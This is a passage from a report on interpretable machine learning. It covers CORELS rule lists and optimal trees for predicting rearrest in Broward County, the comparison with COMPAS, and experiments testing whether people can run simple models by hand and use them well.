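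Ustun and Rudin also tried to reduce the time a doctor spends reading the EEG. Checking for "any pattern above 2 Hz" can mean examining many patterns, so their collaborators at Massachusetts General Hospital asked for the stricter version with at most four inputs, which requires a doctor to look for only three EEG patterns. A fifth input would have raised the AUC from 0.801 to 0.816, but the collaborators turned it down because it could require extra reading. Ustun and Rudin suggest going further by replacing the single penalty C₀ with a separate penalty for each input, based on how hard it is to evaluate.

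## A short rule list and small trees for predicting rearrest

Unlike 2HELPS2B, which requires some addition, a rule list can be run without arithmetic. One of the best-known rule lists predicts whether someone who has just been through a Florida court will face a new criminal charge within two years. Courts in many American states use such predictions in decisions about bail and parole, and some buy them from companies that keep their formulas secret.

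Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, produced the list with an algorithm called CORELS. They trained it on records that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained from Broward County, Florida. The records covered people who received a risk score before trial in 2013 and 2014. After dropping incomplete records, the researchers had 6,907 people, 46% of whom faced a new charge within two years. Researchers often call this outcome rearrest or recidivism, although the data record charges.

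### Running the list

1. If the defendant is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has 2 or 3 prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than 3 prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

Line 1 applies to a 19-year-old man with no criminal record, so the prediction is yes, and nobody needs to look at his record. A 35-year-old woman with three prior offences is too old for lines 1 and 2, and line 3 predicts yes only for people with at least four, so the prediction for her is no.

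The list is short enough that a reader can also spot odd behaviour. The prediction for a 20-year-old woman with two prior offences is no, but it changes to yes on her 21st birthday. For a man with no prior offences, it changes from yes to no on the same birthday. Neither person's risk is likely to change suddenly that day, but the predictions do because of the age bands the researchers chose. Another version of the list in the same paper has a band of 21 to 23 in line 2.

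### A tree with one long branch

A rule list is a decision tree with one long branch, if each line's condition counts as a single question. Answering yes leads to a prediction, and answering no leads to the next question.

A tree can also be converted into a rule list by making each path a rule, but the list can be long. Converted this way, a full tree of depth 10 becomes 1,023 rules of ten conditions each, plus a default.

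If each question may test only one thing, the Broward list becomes a bushier tree:

- Is the defendant 18 to 20?
  - If yes: is the defendant male? A yes means "yes". After a no, more than 3 prior offences means "yes" and fewer means "no".
  - If no: is the defendant 21 or 22?
    - If yes: 2 or more prior offences means "yes" and fewer means "no".
    - If no: more than 3 prior offences means "yes" and fewer means "no".

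This tree has six questions, while the list has only five conditions. The tree is still slightly quicker to run, because no defendant needs more than three questions, whereas some need four checks on the list. The tree is larger because its branches never rejoin, so it has to ask in more than one place whether the defendant has more than three prior offences.

### What CORELS minimises

CORELS looks for the list d with the lowest value of

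R(d) = ℓ(d) + λK

- ℓ(d) is the share of training records that the list gets wrong.
- K is the number of rules, leaving out the default.
- λ is the price of a rule. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule costs as much as getting 1% of the records wrong.

For the list above, λ was 0.005. Each training set had 6,217 records, so a rule had to remove at least 32 mistakes to lower R. The penalty also limits the length of the list. A list with no rules predicts the more common outcome for everyone and is wrong at most half the time, so its R is at most 0.5. A list with more than 100 rules would have penalties totaling over 0.5, so it could not have the lowest R.

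CORELS chooses conditions only from a list that the researchers prepared. Here the list had about 122 entries, such as "18 to 20 and male", and each used at most two facts about the defendant.

### Proving that no better list exists

Even with that menu, there are about 25 billion lists of up to five rules. CORELS avoids checking most of them with a method called branch and bound. It builds lists from the top down, and for each opening it computes the best result that any continuation could achieve. The method works because once a rule has applied to someone, no later rule can change that person's prediction, so mistakes made near the top are permanent.

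In an invented example, 1,000 people have passed through a court, 460 of them faced a new charge, and λ is 0.01.

1. The empty list predicts no for everyone and makes 460 mistakes, so R = 0.46.
2. Try the rule "more than 3 prior offences: yes". It applies to 300 people, of whom 210 faced a new charge, so it makes 90 mistakes. Of the other 700 people, 250 faced a new charge, and the default "no" gets those 250 wrong. R is 0.34 + 0.01 = 0.35, the best so far.
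3. Try "male: yes" as the opening rule instead. It applies to 780 people, of whom 400 faced a new charge, so it makes 380 mistakes. Even if the rest of the list were perfect, R would be at least 0.38 + 0.01 = 0.39.
4. Since 0.39 is worse than 0.35, CORELS discards every list that opens with "male: yes".

With 122 conditions on the menu, that one comparison would eliminate about 206 million lists of up to five rules.

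Two further tricks made the search practical. Openings that contain the same conditions in a different order leave the same people for later rules, so CORELS keeps only the best order. It also counts the mistakes that no list can avoid, which occur when people have identical recorded details but different outcomes. If ten men look the same in the data and six of them faced a new charge, every list gets at least four of them wrong. Including these mistakes raises the bound, so CORELS can discard openings sooner. When Angelino and colleagues switched the second trick off, the search ran for more than two hours and hit its memory limit without finishing.

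With all its speedups turned on, CORELS typically found the best rule list in about a second and proved it was the best in about a minute. The researchers estimated that checking every list of up to ten rules would have taken 21 million years.

The proof applies only to the training records, the menu and the chosen λ. Different age bands might produce a better list, and the best list for past defendants may not be the best for future ones.

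### Extending the search to trees

Older methods such as CART, a standard algorithm for decision trees, are greedy, meaning they pick the question that looks best at each step and never revise that choice. This can fail badly even on tiny problems. Suppose the right answer is yes when exactly one of two boxes has a tick. Checking one box alone doesn't help predict the answer, so a greedy method has no basis for asking about either, although two levels of questions would always give the right answer.

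Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees (GOSDT) applies the CORELS approach to full trees, penalizing each end point instead of each rule. The search is harder because there are many more trees than lists of the same depth, and many trees that look different make identical predictions. But once a question has divided the records into two groups, the algorithm can shorten the search by finding the best subtree for each group separately. According to Billa et al., the first algorithm in this family needed yes-or-no inputs, its successors could handle continuous ones, and the latest use a black-box model's predictions to narrow the search.

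Billa et al. compared GOSDT with ordinary greedy trees on 79 classification datasets. GOSDT's trees were much smaller and only slightly less accurate, but took roughly a hundred times as long to train. The extra training time hardly matters for a model that people will run by hand for years.

### The comparison with COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial risk score that courts in several states use. It runs from 1 to 10 and draws on a questionnaire of more than 130 questions, including whether the person's parents separated and how often the person has moved. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), doesn't publish the formula. Angelino and colleagues counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge, as ProPublica had done.

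They split the Broward records into ten parts and tested on each part in turn, training CORELS on the other nine. Its lists had a mean test accuracy of 0.665, with a standard deviation of 0.018 across the ten tests. COMPAS had a mean of 0.660 and a standard deviation of 0.019. The difference is three or four people in a test group of 692, so the two are effectively tied. Both are only moderately accurate, since predicting "no" for everyone would be right 54% of the time.

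Using only age and prior offences, without the defendant's sex, CORELS produced the same two-rule list in all ten runs. The list predicts rearrest for defendants with more than 3 prior offences, and for those under 25 with 2 or 3. Its accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS.

CORELS had an advantage over COMPAS because it trained on people from the same county as the test group. According to *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020), the makers of COMPAS appear to have developed it for people on parole elsewhere. To measure how much location matters, the researchers trained models in Kentucky and tested them in Broward County. For predicting new charges of any kind within two years, the standard machine-learning models had AUCs 0.035 to 0.060 lower than models trained locally. Reducing COMPAS's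 ten-point score to yes or no also discards some of its information. Even so, a free list of three rules does as well as COMPAS in Broward County, which weakens the case for paying for COMPAS there.

A short list is also easier to check for clerical errors. Angelino and colleagues point out that officials have miscalculated even the Public Safety Assessment, a published score with nine factors, in serious criminal cases. A defendant can verify an age and a count of prior offences much more easily than 130 questionnaire answers.

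### Unequal errors in a model anyone can run

ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among people who were not charged again, COMPAS had flagged black defendants as risky more often than white ones (a higher false positive rate). Among people who were charged again, it had more often failed to flag white defendants (a higher false negative rate).

Angelino and colleagues found the same pattern in their own lists. The false positive rate was much higher for black defendants and the false negative rate was higher for white defendants, with gaps about as large as those for COMPAS. Yet the lists don't use race. In one experiment, the researchers allowed race as a condition, and none of the optimal lists included it.

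This may happen because the list uses prior offences and age, which differ between the groups. Suppose that, among people who will face no new charge, 30% of one group and 15% of another have more than three prior offences. Line 3 alone would wrongly flag all of them, so its false positive rate would be 30% for the first group and 15% for the second. In the Broward data, black defendants had 4.4 prior crimes on average and white defendants had 2.6. Black defendants were also younger, which affects how often lines 1 and 2 flag them.

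Anyone who can run the list can trace the disparity to particular lines and argue about them. For example, critics of risk scores say that criminal records partly reflect where the police make arrests, which would be a reason to object to line 3. COMPAS offers no such lines to examine, so ProPublica had to fit its own model to the scores, and that model gave weight to race. Wang and colleagues argue that this was misleading, because a model fitted to the scores can depend on race even if COMPAS does not.

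Being able to run the list by hand doesn't settle what counts as fair. One common standard requires a given risk score to correspond to the same actual risk in every group. Another requires people with the same outcome to have similar average scores across groups. Except in special cases, no score can meet both standards when the groups have different rates of new charges. People have to choose between them, and a transparent model can at most help people see what each choice involves.

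### Does simplicity cost accuracy?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped create CORELS and RiskSLIM, argues that high-stakes decisions based on structured data rarely need a black box. Structured data are tables in which each column is meaningful, such as age or number of arrests. In 2019 she gave a general reason to expect simple models to do well. Many quite different models often come very close to the best achievable accuracy, and at least one model in such a large and varied collection is likely to be simple.

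Angelino and colleagues compared CORELS with eight other algorithms on the Broward data, including random forests, which average the votes of many trees, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. Noise probably explains much of this. When people with the same recorded details go on to do different things, a more complicated model can be only slightly more accurate than a simple one.

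Her argument concerns what is likely, so it has to be checked on each dataset. It also leaves open how simple the simple model can be. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, treat the tradeoff between accuracy and simplicity as a curve. They set a limit on complexity, such as the number of questions in a tree, find the most accurate model within it, and repeat for other limits. On that view, the accuracy given up for interpretability on a dataset depends on how small the model must be.

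Rudin's own group has published some of the best evidence that very small models can predict less well than larger ones. Wang, Rudin and colleagues tested models on 1,954 people in Broward County and about 250,000 records from Kentucky. The table gives AUCs for predicting any new offence within two years. In Kentucky, only charges that led to a conviction counted.

| Model | Work needed to run it in Kentucky | AUC, Kentucky | AUC, Broward |
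|---|---|---|---|
| RiskSLIM | 3 checks and a sum | 0.708 | 0.624 |
| Public Safety Assessment | 7 factors and a sum | 0.711 | 0.605 |
| Decision tree (CART) | at most 10 questions | 0.746 | 0.613 |
| Additive stumps (a sum of yes-or-no items) | 28 checks and a sum of decimals | 0.748 | 0.651 |
| Explainable boosting machine (an additive model) | a curve or chart for every input | 0.751 | 0.664 |
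| Logistic regression, no limit on inputs | a weight for every input | 0.745 | 0.670 |
| XGBoost (many trees added together) | 100 or more trees | 0.759 | 0.655 |
| COMPAS | unpublished | not tested | 0.631 |

In Kentucky, XGBoost's AUC was 0.051 higher than RiskSLIM's, which means it ranked about five more pairs correctly in every 100. XGBoost had the highest AUC on all twelve outcomes that Wang and colleagues examined there, and its lead over RiskSLIM ranged from 0.027 to 0.069. RiskSLIM's three items are whether the person has at least two, three and five prior arrests. It ranks people less accurately because these items sort everyone in the state into just four levels of risk.

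Slightly larger models avoid most of that loss. The decision tree is only 0.013 behind XGBoost, and a person can run it by answering at most ten questions, although the whole tree may contain hundreds. The additive stumps model is 0.011 behind. At five seconds a step, its 28 checks and 28 additions would take a little under five minutes.

Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretable models predict about as well as black boxes. Their tables support this more strongly for the best interpretable models, usually the boosting machine and the additive stumps, than for the ones a judge could run in a few seconds.

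In the Broward column, COMPAS had an AUC of 0.631, well below the 0.670 of ordinary logistic regression, so the tie with COMPAS was a modest achievement. The small decision tree did worst of the newly trained models, at 0.613. With so few people, the figures are uncertain by around 0.02, but the tree also trailed on most of the other outcomes. The same kinds of model were nearly level in the study by Angelino and colleagues, partly because it measured accuracy on yes-or-no predictions, which ignores how well a model ranks people within the "yes" and "no" groups. A court that only wants a yes or no loses little by using the list, but one that wants to rank defendants may lose more.

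Billa et al. made a wider comparison of 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They tested no black boxes, so their benchmark can't show whether interpretable methods predict less accurately than black boxes do. On the 79 classification datasets, the results overlapped too much to rank the methods clearly, though the boosting machine did slightly better than the rest and one older method did poorly. This is consistent with Rudin's view that many models can perform almost equally well.

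On the 137 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a quantity, small trees ranked in the bottom group with plain linear models. Billa et al. had limited the trees to six levels. The boosting machine ranked first, but a direct comparison of scores found no significant difference between it and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Some of those formulas would be easy to work out with a calculator, so the trees' poor results don't show that every simulatable model does badly at regression. Symbolic regression did fall behind on larger datasets, probably because its bias toward short formulas kept it from using the extra detail.

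The Kentucky results fit this pattern, since the black boxes had their small but consistent lead on the larger dataset. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two places differ in many other ways. It is reasonable to expect that a model with a handful of rules loses little accuracy when records are few and outcomes are noisy, and more as the data grow.

### What trees cannot compress

Some simple procedures have no small tree. One example is deciding whether the number of ticks on the 20-box form from earlier in the report is odd. Every path through the tree has to check all 20 boxes, so the tree has 1,048,576 end points, which would fill about 21,000 pages at 50 to a page.

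A clerk can follow one of the tree's 20-question paths quickly, but could do the task just as quickly without the tree by turning a coin over at every tick. The coin works because the clerk only needs to know whether the number of ticks so far is odd or even. A tree can't use this fact because its branches never rejoin. If they could, the diagram would need one question for the first box and two for each of the other 19, or 39 in total.

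A penalty on size makes the problem worse. Suppose all the forms are equally common and each end point adds a penalty of 0.005. A tree that stops early is right only half the time, and finishing a path fixes only about one form in a million, so the best tree under this objective asks no questions and always gives the same answer. A search like GOSDT's would return that useless tree, along with a valid proof that no other tree scores better.

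Courts and hospitals often need to add up risk factors. For example, a prediction might be yes when at least 10 of 20 factors are present. A decision tree that checks one factor at a time can stop only after finding 10 present or 11 absent, so the smallest possible tree has 352,716 end points. A points score can make the same prediction by giving each factor one point and using a cut-off of 10. The choice between a tree and a score can therefore matter more than how thoroughly an algorithm searches for the best tree.

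### Conditions that a prediction does not need

Even in a small tree, the path to a prediction can explain it poorly. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) compared the conditions along a path with the smallest sets of facts that guarantee the same prediction.

One of their examples has four yes-or-no inputs. The answer is yes if the first two are both yes, or if the last two are. A standard algorithm produces a tree that begins with the first input. For someone with the values yes, no, yes, yes, the path checks all four inputs, although the last two are enough to determine the answer. With more pairs of inputs, the path can grow to any length while two inputs are still enough. Removing questions from the tree doesn't help, because it needs all of them to give the right answers.

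The tree version of the Broward list has the same problem. For a 20-year-old woman with five prior offences, the path is "18 to 20, not male, more than 3 prior offences". The last condition is enough, since the tree predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, regardless of age or sex. Someone who read the path as an explanation might tell her that her age and sex had contributed to the prediction.

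Paths with unneeded conditions are common in practice. In some of the trees that Izza and colleagues trained on public datasets, such paths covered up to 98% of the possible inputs. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), the same researchers also found them in textbook examples and in provably optimal sparse trees. They warn that in medicine an unneeded condition could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter.

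They conclude that decision trees shouldn't count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. Simulatability is a different standard, and a path with unnecessary conditions still meets it. A program can also remove these conditions easily. For each condition on the path, it checks whether any path to the opposite prediction would become possible without it, and drops the condition if none would. For the 20-year-old woman, every path to "no" requires fewer offences than she has, so the program can drop her age and sex and leave only her record.

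## Experiments in which people ran models by hand

Researchers have tested whether people can run simple models correctly by giving volunteers a model and an input and asking for the model's prediction. A few have also tested whether people who can run a model use it better, and those results are much less encouraging.

### Three small models on a worksheet

Dylan Slack and colleagues carried out the most direct experiment in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They tested whether people could run a model on one input, which is Lipton's simulatability, and whether they could then say how the answer would change if the input changed slightly. A defence lawyer whose client has received a computed risk score might need both skills, to check the calculation and to argue about how much one fact about the client affected the score.

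The researchers recruited 1,000 people with at least a high-school education through the online platform Prolific and paid each $3.50. Each person ran a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a tiny neural network, in random order. The models were trained on artificial data with two, three or five inputs. The inputs had names like a and b so that nobody could guess answers from subject knowledge. Every answer was yes or no. The analysis covers the 930 people who solved a simple addition problem and said they had made a full effort.

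The tree appeared as a flow chart. The other two models appeared as worksheets with a blank for every product and sum, and the network took up one page per layer. In one of the networks, a was −85 and b was −17, and the worksheet went like this:

1. The first unit computes −2.42×(−85) + 0×(−17) + 0.84 = 206.54. The second comes to 16.42 in the same way. The third comes to −112.91, which ReLU turns into 0.
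2. Three more units each multiply those results by three further weights and add a constant. Their totals are −0.83, −221.19 and −85.06, so all three become 0.
3. The output unit multiplies the three zeros by its own weights and adds its constant, −4.78. Converted into a probability, that is under 1%, so the answer is no.

(The paper describes its networks as having one middle layer, but this worksheet has two.)

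The run takes 18 multiplications. The follow-up question changed a to −89, and someone who understood the first run could answer it without repeating the arithmetic. This change makes the first two units larger and leaves the third at 0. The next layer multiplies the first two only by zero or negative weights, so its units stay at 0 and the answer is still no. People spent much less time on the follow-up questions than on the first ones, which suggests that they were reasoning from their earlier work instead of starting again.

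| Model | Right on the first input | Right after a small change | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 of 930 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People did much better with the tree than with the other two models on both tasks. On the first, the difference between logistic regression and the network was not statistically significant. On the second, people did no better with the network than guessing would explain.

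### How many people could really run them

The researchers chose the inputs so that half of the right answers were yes, so someone who guessed would be right half the time. For a rough estimate of how many people did more than guess, suppose a share k of people run the model without error and everyone else guesses. The share of right answers is then c = k + (1 − k)/2, which gives k = 2c − 1.

For the tree, c is 717/930, or 0.771, which makes k 54%. k is 27% for logistic regression and 20% for the network. The paper's confidence intervals are wide because they allow for many statistical tests, and they put k at 46–62%, 18–38% and 10–30%, in the same order. After the small change to the input, the same correction gives 55%, 25% and 7%.

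The assumption is crude, because people can make mistakes without guessing at random. A mistake does not always change a yes-or-no answer. In the network above, an error would have to raise the final total by 4.78 to turn the no into a yes, so some of the people who answered correctly had probably made mistakes, and the 20% estimate may be too high. But someone who misread a minus sign every time could do worse than a guesser and pull the estimate down. Asking for the final number instead of a yes or no would have removed most of this doubt.

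Even so, nearly half of these people apparently could not reliably follow the flow chart, and almost three quarters could not work through a weighted sum of at most five inputs. Many probably did not understand what they were supposed to do on the worksheets, as Slack and colleagues suspected for the logistic regression and the network. Careless arithmetic is unlikely to be the main reason, because at the 99.9% accuracy per step assumed earlier, a person would finish 100 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time. The study tested members of the public on a first attempt, with written instructions and nobody to ask. A clerk or nurse who ran the same model every day would presumably do far better.

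### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues also proposed using the operation count to predict how hard any kind of model is to run by hand. The operation count is the number of basic operations a computer performs when it runs the model on a particular input. To get it, they rewrote the prediction program for each kind of model so that it logged every operation.

Each question in a tree takes three operations: checking whether the path has ended, looking up a value, and comparing that value with a cut-off. Reaching the end point takes two more. One example tree takes 17 operations for an input that needs five questions and 32 for an input that needs ten. The count therefore depends on the path an input takes, unlike the decision complexity of Jo and colleagues.

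The researchers preregistered two predictions, that people would take longer and that they would make more mistakes as the count rose. The first prediction held. Some runs of the network took more than 30 minutes, and the researchers suspected that people finished them mainly because they feared losing their pay. They concluded that even these networks would not be simulatable under any time pressure. At the five seconds a step assumed earlier in this report, a person could complete 360 steps in 30 minutes, so five seconds is probably too short for people multiplying decimals.

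The second prediction held clearly only for trees. Accuracy showed no clear trend within the logistic regressions or within the networks. But people consistently failed on the largest networks, which led the researchers to suggest that people struggle to run models with more than roughly 100 operations.

That figure is a weak basis for a general limit. Only the networks had counts that high, and their counts did not overlap with those of the logistic regressions, so nobody knows how people would have done with a logistic regression of the same length. People also worked through the tree by making comparisons on a picture, while for the other two models they did multiplication on a form, which ran over several pages for the network. They may have failed on large networks because there were too many steps, because layers are confusing, or because the form was tedious.

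The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the number of operations or the networks themselves caused the failures. Separating these causes would require testing trees, logistic regressions and networks at, say, 30, 60 and 100 operations each, all on the same kind of form. The researchers had planned to include a dataset with ten inputs, which would have produced longer logistic regressions, but dropped it when pilot studies showed how long people were taking.

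### Which steps are hard

The operation count gives the same weight to comparing −85 with a cut-off as to multiplying it by −2.42. Other researchers have tried to measure how much harder some steps are than others. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) generated 1,000 random equations and collected answers about them from 334 people reached through university mailing lists, Reddit and Twitter.

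Each person got eight multiple-choice questions. Four were about simulatability, such as the value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. The top is 41 and the cosine of 3.14 is almost exactly −1, so the answer is about −41. The other four were about decomposability, such as whether an equation ever becomes negative as one input varies. The researchers grouped similar equations and scored each group by multiplying the share of right answers by people's average confidence. They then fitted a formula to the scores, on a scale where 100 would mean that everybody was right and fully confident:

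score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n₁ − 3.4n₂ − 4.5n₃

- ℓ is the length of the equation, counting every variable, constant and operation.
- n₁ is the number of operations.
- n₂ is the number of operations other than adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, such as a cosine or a square root.
- n₃ is the number of times one of those harder operations acts directly on the result of another.

The equation above has a length of 10 and five operations, one of which is a cosine. Its score is 79.1 − 2 − 2.5 − 3.4 = 71.2. Replacing the cosine with the cosine of a sine adds one to all four counts and lowers the score by 8.6. Adding one more variable with a plus sign lowers it by only 0.9, so a single nested function lowers the score about as much as nine or ten extra terms in a sum.

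The formula is based on 73 data points and explains only about half of the variation in them. Because the score combines running an equation, understanding its behaviour and feeling confident, it can't show which of the three a nested function harms. Virgolin and colleagues used the formula in symbolic regression, setting the search to favour high scores instead of short equations. On most of their datasets, the resulting equations fitted the data better than those found by favouring short ones. They were often slightly longer but contained fewer sines and exponentials. The researchers judged them at least as easy to interpret as the shorter ones, but did not test that on people.

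Some parts of rules are also harder to work through than others. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested people on decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. The rules described which meals and medicines suited various aliens, so that people couldn't rely on prior knowledge. A typical rule specified which foods an alien would accept if it was calm, or if it was nodding and the weather was sunny. People had to pick a meal that the rules allowed, check a meal that someone else had suggested, or work out whether changing one fact would change the answer.

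The researchers varied the rules and timed the correct answers. Each extra line added about one second. Each new concept, meaning a condition that recurs in several rules, added about six seconds, so going from one concept to five added over 20 seconds. Repeating the same condition in more of the rules made little difference. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept in full each time than when the rules defined it once and then referred to it by name. Programmers and mathematicians usually expect named definitions to help. They may not have helped here because people had to look in two places to apply a single rule.

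None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, which seems to conflict with the results for trees in the study by Slack and colleagues. Differences in design explain much of this. Lage and colleagues told people to put accuracy first and speed second, and set no time limit, so anyone who found a question hard could take longer. In their pilot studies, time limits had made accuracy much worse. They also kept only 367 of their 900 recruits, mostly because the rest had failed the practice questions. Their results therefore show how complexity affects people who can already run the rules, while the 930 people in the other study included many who could not.

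*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of the research with 600 recruits, found small drops in accuracy as the rules got longer, so the finding that length has no effect on accuracy is not completely secure. Even if people run a model correctly, it is not simulatable if they take too long.

### Apartment prices with the weights on show

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can run a model know better when to rely on it. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people in the United States estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of Manhattan with the help of a linear model.

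The model came in four versions, with either two or eight inputs and with its weights either shown or hidden. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. They also saw the same prediction, because the researchers had chosen apartments for which the two-input and eight-input models agreed after rounding. Any difference in people's behaviour therefore came from the way the model was presented.

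The two-input model was very easy to run:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, that gives $1,015,000, which the screen rounded to $1 million.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves. A fifth group estimated the prices without a model.

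People who could see the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions most accurately. Those who could see the weights of the eight-input model guessed less accurately than people who saw no weights at all. Seeing a linear model's weights therefore helped people simulate it only when the model was small. Most researchers would readily call a linear model with eight weights interpretable.

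More surprisingly, when estimating the selling price, people with the open two-input model stayed no closer to its predictions than people with the hidden eight-input model did to theirs. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions, so they would have done better to follow it. Still, people with any version of the model made better estimates than people with none.

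The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overpriced them because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which the two-input model predicts 3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000. People who had a model overestimated this apartment's price compared with the group that had none, and those who could see the weights corrected the prediction less than those who could not.

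The other apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model priced it at $1,190,000. People who saw the model's weights and people who didn't departed from its prediction by similar amounts, though the estimates of those who saw the weights were further from the sale price. People who had no model gave the most accurate estimates.

New York prices are unusually high, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and divided the prices by ten. The results were nearly the same. As before, people who saw the model's weights corrected its price for the three-bathroom apartment less than people who did not.

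The researchers had used the weights to find the model's fault. They noticed how much it added to the price for a bathroom and designed an apartment to exploit that. Seeing the weights did help them catch the model's errors, but they were experts looking for a weakness, and they had time to study the formula. The participants were pricing one apartment after another, and nothing in the task prompted them to ask when the formula would fail.

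### Why visible weights might hide a mistake

The third experiment changed the order by having a thousand new people estimate the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model. They then saw its predictions alongside their first estimates, which they could revise. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice, which is the size of a person's revision divided by the gap between the first estimate and the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and moves to $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5.

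The weight of advice was about the same for the open two-input model and the hidden eight-input one, so by this measure too, people did not follow the simpler model more closely. Attributing the hidden model's predictions to a human expert instead of a model made no significant difference either. But people who saw a model's weights were no longer worse than others at correcting its overpricing of apartments.

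The researchers had asked for all the first estimates at the start because of a problem in a pilot study, where people made their first estimate for each apartment just before seeing the prediction for it. Those with the open two-input model soon began to give first estimates close to the predictions they had not yet seen, probably because they had memorised the price of a bathroom and of a square foot. They could then easily run the model in their heads. This may also be a drawback, because someone who has adopted the model's formula no longer has an independent opinion to check it against.

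Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had two explanations for the difference between the experiments. One was anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people could still see their guess about the model's prediction when they made their final estimate. Those who could run the model had correctly guessed that its prediction for the three-bathroom apartment would be high. Those who couldn't see how it worked tended to assume that it would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower, which gave them a better anchor. The other was information overload. The weights and sums on the screen may have taken up so much attention that people failed to notice anything odd about the apartment.

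The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the anchor by no longer asking them to guess the model's prediction. It used only the two-input model, and half of the participants saw a red warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. One such apartment had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, and the formula priced it at $1,140,000. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the weights once again made smaller corrections than those who didn't. Corrections were larger with the warning and no longer differed significantly between the open and hidden models.

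The effect appeared without an anchor, so anchoring cannot fully explain it. The result fits the overload account, but the researchers did not measure what people noticed, and two weights and a constant are not much information. The weights may instead have made the high price look justified. Three bathrooms at $350,000 each come to $1,050,000, and a person who sees that sum has a reason to accept the total. The fourth experiment cannot separate the two accounts, because a warning about the bathrooms would both draw attention to the layout and undermine that reason.

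The researchers make three practical suggestions that are reasonable under either explanation. They propose warning people about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate before showing them the model's, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them. They also note that they tested members of the public on one kind of model and one task, and that doctors or judges might behave differently. People may also have distrusted the two-input model because they could see six other facts that it ignored.

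### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments broadly support these findings, though each one differs from the older studies in ways that limit the comparison.

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people either a small decision tree or a list of weights and asked them to predict the output of a neural network. The tree and the weights approximated the network and agreed with it in 90% of the cases shown, so someone who ran either one perfectly would score 90%. Each case was a mushroom or a wine with six attributes. In half of the conditions, the tree had two levels or the list had three weights. In the other half, the tree had three levels or the list had six weights.

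With the explanation on the screen, people who had the mushroom tree were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for those who had the weights. If people always either ran the model perfectly or guessed, they ran the tree in 72% of cases and the weights in 39%. This matches the advantage of trees over weighted sums in the worksheet study. The overall level is higher than in that study, perhaps because the researchers had turned away another 300 people who failed a comprehension test.

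The tree's advantage depended on the data and on having the tree in view. When people had to rely on memory, those who had learned the wine weights scored 72.3% and those who had learned the wine tree scored 63.9%. People with the wine weights were also better at finding a change to one attribute that would reverse the network's answer (43.6% success, against 26.8% with the tree). Rawshan and colleagues think weights suited the wine data because its attributes have a more linear relationship with quality. The size of the tree or list had no significant effect, although the range of sizes was narrow.

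They also asked 24 students to think aloud, and found that those given weights often approximated the sum instead of calculating it. In a computer simulation, this strategy was right only 48.1% of the time on the wines, where the numbers are large and awkward. That is no better than guessing. People may therefore not run a model exactly, even when they could, unless a worksheet requires it.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people follow a model more closely when they can see how it works. In the preregistered study, 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals with help from an additive model, and about half of them saw its charts. Among the participants who had to choose between using the model and relying on themselves, 63.9% of those who saw the charts chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't. People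 who saw the charts were off by 108.8 bicycles on average, and the others by 115.9. Neither difference was statistically significant. Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles had a much larger effect, raising the share who used the model from 51.1% to 73.9%.

This agrees with the apartment experiments, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit. The researchers calculated that they would have needed about 1,300 people to detect an effect of the size they saw. They also couldn't tell whether people had studied the charts, which appeared once, before the predictions began. People can read such charts when they have to. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 25 volunteers, from novices to experts, correctly answered 83.2% of the warm-up questions about a related kind of model.

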